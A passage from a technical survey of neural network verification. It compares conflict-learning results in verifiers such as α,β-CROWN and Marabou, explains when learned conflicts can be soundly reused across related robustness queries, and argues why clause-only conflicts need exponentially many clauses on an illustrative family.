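| BICCOS, tinyimagenet | 131 | 135 | 26 | 22 |

The headline gain of 34% comes from the digits row. The gains in α,β-CROWN are one to four instances per benchmark, and the BICCOS baseline there is surprisingly weak. On the same four sets of instances, Zhou, Brix and colleagues had verified 98, 97, 109 and 140 with the combined setting, more than Davis and Wu verified even with lemmas. The GPUs differ, and the settings may too, so the table shows that the lemmas help a given configuration but not that they improve on the best published results.

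Average tree size fell from 9,096 to 2,652 subproblems on B-Adv and rose slightly on tinyimagenet. Probing took at most 6% of the running time in α,β-CROWN, but 19% for PICID on the digits networks. On the text benchmark, the lemmas also changed the order of the search, and PICID found 575 counterexamples instead of 596.

### Reusing conflicts for another property

Many analyses involve a series of similar queries about one network. For instance, to find the largest perturbation a prediction can withstand, a program verifies one radius after another, and each run normally starts from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse the conflicts learned in one run in later runs.

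Reusing conflicts from an earlier verification run is provably sound if the network is the same, the new input region lies inside the old one, and the new set of forbidden outputs lies inside the old one. Any counterexample to the new property is then also a counterexample to the old one, so it cannot have a combination of phases that the old run excluded.

Without the last condition, reusing a conflict can exclude a real counterexample. For f = 2.5 − (h1 + h2), the verifier learns that neuron 1 cannot be inactive in a counterexample. If the property changes to f = 1.5 − (h1 + h2), the input x1 = 0.9, x2 = −1 violates it, because h2 = 1.9 and f = −0.4. Neuron 1 is inactive there, so the old conflict would exclude this input.

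Because of the input condition, a search for the largest radius can reuse conflicts only at radii smaller than the one where they were learned. If a run at radius 0.08 finds a counterexample or times out, the next run at 0.04 can reuse every conflict learned at 0.08. If the run at 0.04 succeeds, the next one at 0.06 can reuse the conflicts from 0.08 but not those from 0.04.

Inherited conflicts come from a different search tree, so they also avoid the problem with conflicts from the verifier's own tree. Elsaleh and colleagues load them into a SAT solver, which checks every subproblem after the usual bound calculation and either closes it or forces further phases. They tested this in Marabou on finding the robustness radius, splitting the input region, and finding small sets of input features that fix a prediction, with speed-ups of up to 1.9 times.

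### Conflicts that cannot be made short

In the family that needs 3ⁿ leaves, a subproblem can close with open copies left only if other copies have both neurons inactive. Each such copy offsets two open ones. With ten copies and a margin below 1, even the shortest conflict that the relaxation can prove therefore fixes seven phases, with both neurons inactive in three copies and one neuron inactive in a fourth.

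Such conflicts exclude none of the 3ⁿ patterns that make the problem hard, those in which every copy has at least one active neuron. A conflict that excludes one of these patterns must close every copy separately, and each way of closing a copy fits only one of its three remaining phase combinations, so every conflict excludes at most one of the 3ⁿ patterns. A solver that uses conflicts only as clauses therefore needs at least 3ⁿ of them, or 59,049 for ten copies, regardless of its splitting order or how often it restarts.

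The same conflicts are stronger as inequalities. Suppose the verifier first closes the subproblem in which all neurons are active, then considers one where both neurons are active in all copies but one. In the remaining copy, the conflict from the first subproblem reduces to δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1, so h1 + h2 is at most 2 and the subproblem closes without a split. The resulting conflict does not involve that copy. After doing this for each copy in turn, the verifier can leave two copies unsplit, since a conflict limits h1 + h2 to at most 2 in each. It repeats this with more copies unsplit until it reaches the root.

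This schedule needs one bound for every subset of the n copies, or 2ⁿ bounds, which is 1,024 for ten copies. Both the schedule and the family are illustrations, not published results, and a better schedule may exist. The subproblems do not fit into a single search tree, and none of the selection rules described here would find them.
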